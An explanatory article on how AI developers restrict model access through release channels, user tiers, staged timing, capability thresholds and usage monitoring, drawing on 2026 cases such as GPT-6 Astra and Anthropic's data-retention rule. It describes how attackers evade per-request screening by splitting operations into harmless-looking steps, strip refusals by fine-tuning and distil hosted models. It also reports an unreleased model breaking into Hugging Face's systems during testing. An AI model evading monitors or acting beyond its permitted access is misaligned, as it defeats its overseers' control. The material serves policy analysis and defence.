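# Restricting access to AI models by channel, tier and release timing

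## What a developer can and cannot restrict

Developers, the companies and research groups that train AI models, restrict access by limiting who can use a model, what they can do with it and when they get it. They do this partly for commercial reasons and partly to keep dangerous capabilities out of wide circulation. The second aim is difficult because many capabilities are dual use, meaning they serve both protective and harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software, for instance, helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. Removing the capability for everyone would hinder the engineers as much as the intruders, so developers try to vary access by user, use and date. How far they can do so depends mostly on who holds the model's weights.

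### Weights, hosted models and downloaded copies

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small processing units joined by connections. A weight is a number that records the strength of one connection. During training, software shows the network examples and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so the trained weights hold what the model has learned. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Yet the result is a set of computer files, and anyone who has the files and machines able to run them can use and change the model.

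A hosted model stays on servers that the developer or a partner controls. Requests reach it from users of an app, such as a chatbot, or from other software through an interface called an API. The server can check which account sent a request and whether that account has used up its allowance. A classifier may then read the request. This separate AI system checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags. Developers can place a classifier before the model, after it or in both positions, and can update it later. If the request passes, the server runs it through the model's weights, a step called inference, and sends back the answer. The user receives text or an image but never the weights, and the developer can keep a record of the exchange.

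An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Inference runs on the user's own computer or on rented machines, so the developer has no accounts to check or records to read. A classifier runs only if the user chooses to run it. The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. A hospital could fine-tune a general model on radiology scans, and somebody else could use the same technique to train away a model's refusals.

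Running a model can cost far more than getting a copy of its weights. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) put the price of the graphics processors for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, at $200,000 or more, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. By contrast, they noted that a small model distilled from R1, a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, could run on a personal computer. In distillation, one model, the student, is trained on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Because the student needs only the answers, a hosted model can serve as the teacher even when nobody outside the developer has seen its weights.

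### Channel, tier and timing

A developer can restrict access to a model by channel, tier and release timing. The channel is the route by which a model reaches users, such as an app, an API, a cloud platform or a download. A developer can choose different channels for models of different sizes. In the Celer 2.6 family of language models, the smallest is available as open weights, and the two larger ones are available only under licence or through a managed API, according to the *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026).

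An access tier is a class of users with its own permissions on the same model or family of models. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI restrict high-risk cybersecurity uses in the public versions of their models and offer less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals (*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, 2026).

Restricting by timing means giving a model to some people before others. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected firms use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, before other firms could get anything comparable. This case suggests that the three means of restriction overlap in practice, because releasing a model early to chosen firms also restricts it by tier.

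### The release gradient

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out a scale of six levels of release, whereas much of the debate has only contrasted open with closed. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, which runs a large model-sharing platform, based the scale on how developers released systems that generate text, images and other content between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
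|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer announces, if anything | Imagen (Google) |
| Gradual or staged | Use successive versions as the developer releases them | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tune | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the model themselves, without every other component | OPT-175B (Meta) |
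| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the training data and code | GPT-J (EleutherAI), BLOOM (BigScience) |

Outsiders can audit and study systems lower in the table more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over misuse. Solaiman did not treat the top as the safe default. A closed system leaves decisions with a few wealthy companies, and outsiders have to judge it by samples that the developer may have picked because they look good.

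In Solaiman's scheme, hosted, API and downloadable systems can each be either public or gated, meaning limited to people the developer selects. Gating is harder to enforce on downloadable systems, because a developer can revoke a hosted account but cannot fully monitor whether an approved researcher passes a downloaded file to a colleague. Solaiman still counted gating as a useful barrier. Weights can also leak before the developer releases them, as happened in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI opened a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion.

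Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it is a schedule that can lead from almost any level to a more open one, whereas the other five levels describe what outsiders can reach at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a later version of the scale that leaves staging out and has seven levels. It gives API access with fine-tuning its own level, which makes sense because a customer who can retrain a hosted model has much more influence over it than one who can only ask it questions. At the open end, it separates releases whose licence restricts use from those with no such restriction, so BLOOM no longer counts as fully open.

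*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) divides the open end further, into partially open models, open-weight models, systems that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition (which asks for detailed information about the training data but not necessarily all of the data) and fully open source AI, where everything needed to reproduce the system is public. These distinctions matter a great deal to a scientist who wants to rebuild a model, but less for restricting access. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that access to the weights is what lets somebody repurpose a model, and every level from downloadable onwards includes it.

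### Structured access

Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford argued for the gradient's middle levels in *Structured Access* (2022), a year before the gradient appeared. Researchers at the time were debating publication norms, or which papers, code and models to share. Shevlane thought this question too narrow, because a model is both information, in a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that they can use. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

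Shevlane considers holding back selected information a poor substitute because no amount of know-how enables only the good uses. The example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built and found prone to offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model until they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of it.

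Structured access combines two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software and others into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer worried about medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data or refuse customers who want to diagnose patients. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. Shevlane includes both kinds because AI is also dual use on a second level, in that people can modify a system designed only for beneficial purposes to serve harmful ones.

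Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and prohibited others, such as spam. It judged a third group, including social media posts, case by case. It could also monitor customers' behaviour, cut off those who broke the rules and change the rules later. Shevlane considered it difficult to impose similar limits on software that runs on the user's own hardware, but did not rule it out. Developers could use licence keys or encrypted weights, for example, and a self-driving car may need such limits because it cannot rely on a connection.

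One worry is that structured access concentrates power in developers, who may also be selling the service. Shevlane gave two main answers. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead. The second is that open release spreads power less than people assume. It lets each user do what they like with the technology but gives nobody a say over what others do with it, and employers or police forces may be better placed to benefit from it than the people they watch. The second answer is a good argument against the claim that publishing weights is democratic in itself. But it does little to support structured access unless outside bodies do set the rules, because when the developer alone sets them, users can't use the technology as they like and have no say over how others use it.

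### Who can really use a model, and who decides

Work since 2025 has extended both ideas. Solaiman and colleagues distinguished release (whether a component is available at all) from access (whether people can use it in practice). They divided access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skills and the ability to fine-tune) and utility (such as languages and the length of text a model can take in). A university may be unable to use a model whose weights are public because it lacks the processors to run it, while a polished app can let someone with bad intentions and few computer skills use a closed model. In the United Nations University study *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues likewise treat openness as a matter of degree and stress that an open licence does not supply the data, computing power or expertise a system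 needs.

Structured access mainly aims to prevent harmful uses. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) also considers who should get access first. It proposes differential access, which means shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones and deny access to the riskiest by default, with exceptions for a few defenders. The reasoning is that denying everyone access would not stop attackers, who may turn to open models, steal a model or develop their own.

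Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take the decision away from developers and give it to regulating bodies. They sort whole systems, rather than users of one model, into three tiers: learning, exploration and frontier. Each system gets a score from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes of the field it works in (D) and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S), and the highest score decides:

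T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A teaching assistant with frontier capabilities would therefore land in tier 3, whatever its purpose. A second rule caps the breadth of access X, which runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download for all):

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The cap B cannot rise as capability, autonomy or stakes increase, and it cannot fall as demonstrated safety increases. Toh and Jain give no measured values for B, so a regulator can use the formula to rank cases but not yet to decide how much access a particular model should get.

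### What a developer can take back

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, marks a break in the spectrum of access at the point where weights become public. A developer can update the filters on a hosted model, monitor its use, revoke a customer's access or shut the model down, but it can do none of this to copies people already hold. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model from their pages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual users with bad intentions. Removal does not stop a determined person from finding a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it.

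A licence can still forbid certain uses after the weights are released, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can often enforce such a licence. They cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban.

A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but it cannot undo the release once they are public. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) therefore advises developers who intend to publish weights to begin with a hosted or otherwise controlled release, and to go further only once enough time has passed without substantial harm and they are sufficiently confident in their handling of the risks. It also notes that a leak has the same effect as publication, because the developer cannot shut down what others build with the leaked weights.

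Delaying a release makes researchers and smaller organisations wait longer for a model they can adapt and examine. The developer's loss of control over a local copy also guarantees continuity for the user. Solaiman and colleagues observe that a local copy stays the same version and depends on no outside provider, while the model behind an API can change without notice.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) disputes how much difference it makes whether a model is hosted or published. Researchers have weakened safeguards by fine-tuning hosted models as well as open-weight ones, so hosting does not make a model tamper-proof, and limiting downloads solves only part of the problem. Toh and Jain answer that a provider can detect such an attack through its own fine-tuning service and revoke the resulting model, which it cannot do once a model has been downloaded. Hosting therefore still gives a developer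 more ability to respond after an attack.

A developer can stop further requests to a hosted model by closing a user's account, but the user keeps the answers already received. Those answers can be used to train another model, and some researchers have fine-tuned a capable one on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

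## Deciding whether a model needs restricting

A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, so it has to judge the danger before release. A sound decision requires the developer to name a specific harmful use, then estimate how much the model would add to that harm, how much of the increase a restriction would prevent, and what benefits legitimate users would lose.

### Marginal risk

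A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing this risk in open-weight models. The analyst first identifies the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources, and then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models increase the risk beyond that baseline, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

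Biological weapons show why it matters what information is already available. An open-weight language model can describe a dangerous pathogen accurately, but so can public websites. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. A test that only recorded whether the model answered would not have made that comparison. Both studies date from 2024, so their findings may not apply to later models.

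An analyst can also compare publishing the weights with offering the same model through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that the API is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds flaws in other software. Attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models successfully for this. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts produce pictures of a specific person. Yet they did not recommend restricting image models in general, because many already ran on a phone or laptop and it was too late to stop them spreading. They preferred action against models tailored to this abuse and against the distribution of the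 images. Restricting a model can therefore do little to reduce harm, even when the model adds a great deal of it.

Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about software flaws is now less convincing, because it assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had a model, GPT-6 Astra, that could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools. Giving defenders a strong model first is one way to make that assumption true, so the paper's analysis offers some support for a temporary restriction.

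### Putting a value on a restriction

A simple formula combines the estimates:

Net monthly value = h·s·m − b·e

Here h is the harm expected each month if anyone can use the model, and s is the share of that harm that only this model makes possible, so h·s is the marginal risk. m is the share of this added harm that the restriction prevents. b is the monthly benefit of open access, and e is the share of that benefit lost to the restriction. Harm and benefit must be in the same unit, such as millions of dollars.

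Suppose h = 100, s = 0.4, m = 0.7, b = 200 and e = 0.05. The restriction prevents 100 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 units of harm and blocks 200 × 0.05 = 10 units of benefit, for a net value of +18. Then another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Attackers can use that one instead, so s falls to 0.1. The restriction now prevents 7 units of harm and still blocks 10 units of benefit, for a net value of −3. Its net value is zero when s is about 0.14.

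This example keeps e fixed, which is probably too pessimistic. Legitimate users can switch to the new model too, so they lose less by being shut out of the old one. If e fell below 0.035, the restriction would still be worth keeping, though it would achieve little.

Even without a rival's release, s tends to fall as training gets cheaper. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) noted that GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020. By September 2022 a developer could in theory train an equally powerful model for $450,000. A developer therefore has to repeat the estimate regularly, especially since open-weight models may be only months behind the best hosted ones.

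The formula treats each month separately, but publication is permanent. When s is uncertain, the option to publish later has its own value, which can justify a restriction whose estimated value this month is slightly negative.

Averages also hide the worst case. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 units of harm gives the same h as a certain loss of 100 units, yet a society might reasonably give up more to avoid the catastrophe. A single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. The people a restriction protects from a cyberattack are mostly not the researchers who lose access to the model. No estimate of h can include harms that nobody has thought of, a limit that Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged in their framework.

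Another problem arises when several developers reason the same way. If five companies offer equally capable models, each can truthfully say that s is near zero for its own model, even though the five together make all of the added harm possible.

### Capability thresholds

The leading developers use capability thresholds in their safety frameworks instead of a sum like this one. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. The developer decides in advance which safeguards that ability would require, and tests its models for it.

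OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks an area only if it could lead to severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021.

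Each area has two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

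Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The other two cover sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. Anthropic's planned safeguards for known weapons include classifiers with exemptions for trusted users, so crossing that threshold leads directly to different tiers of access.

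None of the four covers cyberattacks, even though Anthropic limited Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. So a company may restrict a model for a danger that its framework does not list. Google DeepMind has a similar framework, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it first published in 2024. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

Unlike marginal risk, OpenAI's thresholds use a fixed baseline. When OpenAI asks whether a model helps novices make weapons, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021, not those available now. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons has a similar baseline, the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release lowers s in the formula but doesn't affect a comparison with a fixed baseline, so developers can't use each new release to justify the next.

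Both companies still take rivals into account elsewhere. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic defends going ahead partly because it contributes little to that risk, the report must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors'. If that argument is a major part of its justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

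Anthropic's original, stricter policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but every rival could use it too, which is how five companies can each set s near zero. Requiring the trust's approval makes the argument harder to use casually, but gives no one outside Anthropic a veto.

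### How a threshold worked in practice

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, before testing was finished, the company determined that Astra might have reached that level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it could not rule Critical out. The company therefore paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

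Astra then scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included material from the benchmark, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke through the defences of a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

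Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly, as it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026). The rating had delayed the release and changed who could use which abilities. A small group of testers got access for advanced cybersecurity work first, and more defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a model that refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure is not an estimate of m, because classifiers and monitoring may stop some of what the model accepts, and real attackers may try things that the testers did not. OpenAI also expected its safeguards to slow or block some legitimate work, including defensive work, and this is part of b·e in the formula.

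The case also exposed a weakness in using release as the main trigger. Another unreleased OpenAI model had already broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, so restricting customers' access would not have prevented the harm. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework to combine safeguards for training and deployment.

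### The case for restricting highly capable models

Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had done more good than harm for most software and AI, and thought the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. But they expected some later models to be too dangerous to publish, at least initially. They were mainly concerned about extreme risk, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society.

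People who favour openness often argue that publishing software helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can look for flaws and a patch usually fixes them for good. Seger and colleagues doubted that this applies to highly capable AI models. Drawing on earlier work by Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, they considered whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether each side could apply it, how many people would work on defences, whether good fixes existed and how easily they would spread. Flaws in AI models are slow and expensive to study, and the fixes are often neither simple nor complete. Anyone who wants to exploit a flaw also has a reason to keep the uncorrected model.

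Another reply is that few people have the skills and hardware to misuse a large model. Seger and colleagues answered that using a model costs far less than making one. They estimated that Meta spent $1.7 million to $3.4 million training Llama 2 70B, while running it cost 0.2 to 6 cents per 750-word prompt. Some attacks might need only a few answers from the model.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argued that running and fine-tuning the largest current models takes so much computing power and expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced attackers. That leaves fewer likely attackers, but they are the ones who can do the most damage. Tse and colleagues also pointed out that a single group can strip the safeguards from a model and pass the altered copy to many others.

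Seger and colleagues also argued that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways, such as special access for researchers and auditors, staged release and wider participation in decisions about AI. They conceded that these alternatives have their own shortcomings. A model might become safe to publish later, as society's defences improve.

### The case for openness

Special access does not support every use of open weights. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending confidential data to another company. Some safety research requires the weights themselves, and researchers who simulate toxic speech need a model without filters. Scientists also have trouble repeating an experiment when a company retires the hosted model they used. Open weights also let many people, rather than one developer, decide what behaviour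 is acceptable for a model. They can make society less dependent on a single model whose flaws would affect every product built on it.

Kapoor and colleagues qualified several of these benefits. For example, weights alone reveal little about the training data, and developers of open models usually lack the user feedback that helps companies improve hosted models.

They criticized the evidence for restriction. They examined seven studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, which they judged to contain no evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open models increase the danger.

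How much this criticism matters depends on who has the burden of proof. If a developer may publish a model until somebody shows that it adds harm, gaps in the evidence favour openness. But there is no record of a new kind of catastrophe before it happens, and OpenAI accepts in its framework that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. The demand for evidence is reasonable for most models, because publishing them risks limited damage and restricting them has definite drawbacks. It is much less convincing for a model that passes a test like those OpenAI gave Astra, since a mistake could do severe and permanent harm.

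Supporters of openness now partly share this view. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights. They defended open weights as a way to spread power, keep data under local control and let defenders run models on their own machines. But they recommended lower triggers for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can no longer step in after release. They would set the safety margin according to where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. They left out the risk of humans losing control of AI because they found no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse.

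Hosting a model does not prevent misuse either. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 paper by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. A developer that sets m close to 1 simply because it hosts the model will therefore overestimate the value of its restriction.

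### Do restrictions concentrate power?

When a developer restricts a model with valuable abilities, it also chooses who benefits. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, and by June 2026 Anthropic had given access to more than 200 companies and governments. A security firm without access may lose customers to one that has it, even if its staff are just as good. The formula leaves out this harm unless b includes fair competition.

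RUSI accepted that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but asked who sets them, by what published criteria, and what an applicant can do after a refusal. Each company currently answers these questions in its own way. RUSI warned that without a common standard, each company also has to negotiate alone with governments, which makes it easier for them to pressure it. Government involvement doesn't necessarily make the process more open, since the US government's threshold for early access to models is classified. RUSI also expected countries that feel shut out to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which would weaken the restriction.

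Publishing the weights would spread access but not entirely remove the concentration. Kapoor and colleagues noted that few organisations can afford to train a leading model and that open weights are unlikely to reduce a few firms' control over the supply of specialised chips. The objection is strongest when a company restricts access by private criteria and allows no appeal, and weaker when an outside body sets the rules, as Shevlane suggested.

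### Are the danger claims marketing?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful it is. RUSI reported that some observers saw the limited release of Mythos as a publicity stunt. Similar doubts go back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. RUSI thought these companies had long been sincerely worried while also wanting to impress investors. Axios observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from hacking tools while keeping them away from criminals, at a time when both companies were considering selling shares to the public.

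A warning can be true even if the company has a commercial motive for giving it, so it is more useful to look at what the company did and what others can check than at its motive. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Both choices are expensive for a company that only wants publicity. OpenAI also began reporting the two previously unknown flaws from its tests to the maintainers of the affected software, who can check whether the flaws are real.

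This is good evidence that the model is dangerous, but it does not show that the danger is unique to that model, so the company could still be exaggerating its lead. RUSI noted that some open-weight models were closing in on the best hosted ones in cybersecurity tests, although the hosted models still did better at the most difficult kinds of attack. The marketing objection is therefore strongest against a high estimate of s. A developer could answer it by running the best open-weight models through the same tests and publishing the results beside its own.

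## Choosing the channel

Once a developer has decided to restrict a model, it has to choose a channel. With each step from internal use towards downloadable weights, the developer gives up some control and users gain more freedom.

### Six channels compared

The table starts with the channel where the developer gives up least. "Copying" means copying the weights, not distilling the model from its answers.

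| Channel | Can the developer see use? | Can it cut use off? | Can it stop modification? | Can it stop copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, barring theft or a leak |
| Its own app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, barring theft or a leak |
| Its own API | Yes, but often not the customer's own users | Yes | Yes, unless it offers fine-tuning | Yes, barring theft or a leak |
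| A cloud company's platform | Partly, since the cloud company may hold the records | Yes, with the cloud company's help | Yes, unless the platform offers fine-tuning | Yes, if the cloud company also protects the weights |
| Installation on a customer's machines | Only what the installation reports back | Only if the software needs renewal or a connection | Only while its technical protection holds | Only while its technical protection holds |
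| Downloadable weights | No | No | No | No |

Internal use keeps a model away from criminals but doesn't rule out accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. It also lets a developer share some of a model's benefits without sharing the model. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* A similar search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. A developer that kept such a model in-house could still release the fixes, but it would have to pay for each search and could not examine private systems whose owners won't share them.

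With its own app, the developer deals directly with the user and decides which tools the model can use. An API allows far more automation, but the customer may be a company with thousands of users whom the developer doesn't know. OpenAI therefore forbids customers of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, from reselling their access or building it into products for outsiders. Customers must turn on this access in projects reserved for internal work, and requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from approved network addresses.

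Installing the model on the customer's own machines suits customers such as electricity companies, whose control systems may have no internet connection. The developer has to hand over the weights in some form, so the developer depends on technical protection such as a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor that can use data without showing it to the machine's owner. A licence can expire, but the developer can't monitor how the model is used on a machine that never connects to a network. The customer also physically holds the machine and can spend as long as it likes attacking the protection. If the protection fails once, the weights can spread as if the developer had published them.

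### What monitoring needs

A developer that hosts a model can screen each request as it arrives. A skilled attacker can get around this by dividing an operation into steps that look harmless on their own. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

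An account's request history can provide much stronger evidence of an attacker than a single request. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are 1 to 10,000, and attackers are twice as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of request. One such request only raises the odds to 1 to 5,000. Twenty independent requests of that kind multiply the original odds by 2^20, or about a million, to roughly 105 to 1 in favour of an attacker. Requests from one account are rarely independent, so the real gain would be smaller. But a system that deletes each request without recording anything can't combine this evidence.

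Monitoring needs stored requests and answers, a way to link them to accounts, and enough time to compare them. It also needs someone who can check whether a flag is a mistake. Knowing the customer isn't enough, because attackers sometimes steal a legitimate company's credentials, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* pointed out.

Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, which removes most of this history. Anthropic still keeps the results from its safety classifiers, and OpenAI still keeps images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. Stored classifier results could support a running tally like the one above, but they only record what the classifier was already looking for, so investigating a new kind of attack requires the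 original text.

Many customers have good reasons to object to having their data stored. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and strict rules govern who may see either. A company that lets another supplier store sensitive data may also have to notify its own clients and change its contracts.

### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as a general option for its strongest models. It had just launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Anthropic limits Mythos to selected users. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' storage of prompts and answers for these "Mythos-class" models and later ones with similar abilities. The rule applies on every platform that offers them. It changed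 nothing for people with consumer accounts, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data. It said keeping the data would also help it find and reduce false alarms.

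Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI did not follow, and in August it said a new technique would let it serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

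### Cloud companies as intermediaries

The 30-day rule covers cloud platforms, but which company stores the data depends on the service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Fable 5 through two services. Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's own service bought through Amazon, and Anthropic handles the stored conversations. Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for models from many developers. Conversations on Bedrock stay with AWS, whose staff carry out any human review. AWS does not require customers of the later Fable 5.1 to share their data with Anthropic. Like Bedrock, Google's cloud keeps the stored data within its own systems.

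This arrangement means customers don't have to let another company hold their data. But it keeps the records away from the developer, which probably knows the most about how people misuse its model. An attacker with accounts on Bedrock, Google's cloud and Anthropic's API could leave part of the evidence with each company, and none would see the whole operation unless they shared what they had.

The developer can still withdraw a model from a cloud platform. Fable 5 became unavailable on Bedrock when Anthropic suspended it in June 2026, and AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* announced its return. AWS also wrote that it considers its own responsibilities to the internet and society when releasing models, so a cloud company can restrict access to a model too.

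### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system it designed with more than 100 customers to reconcile monitoring with zero retention. EFS keeps conversations for 30 days in the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer controls the encryption keys. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer to that storage.

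The cloud service periodically runs Anthropic's software to scan the stored records for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which contains the type of harm and the identifiers of the conversations involved, but not their text. The customer's security team investigates and decides how to respond. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the conversations.

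It is less clear how easily the customer can read the records. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, but Exame reported in *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) that the records are in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. Both could be true if the team uses the identifiers to find the same conversations in its own logs, but a company without such logs might have trouble investigating.

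EFS opened as a public beta for eligible organisations on 23 November 2026. It works on Anthropic's own platform, both AWS routes and Google's cloud, but not yet on Microsoft's Foundry. On Anthropic's platform, it covers ordinary requests through the main API, but not uploaded files, batch job results or sessions with Anthropic's hosted agents, according to Exame. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, so for some organisations it temporarily gave up the monitoring it had called necessary in June.

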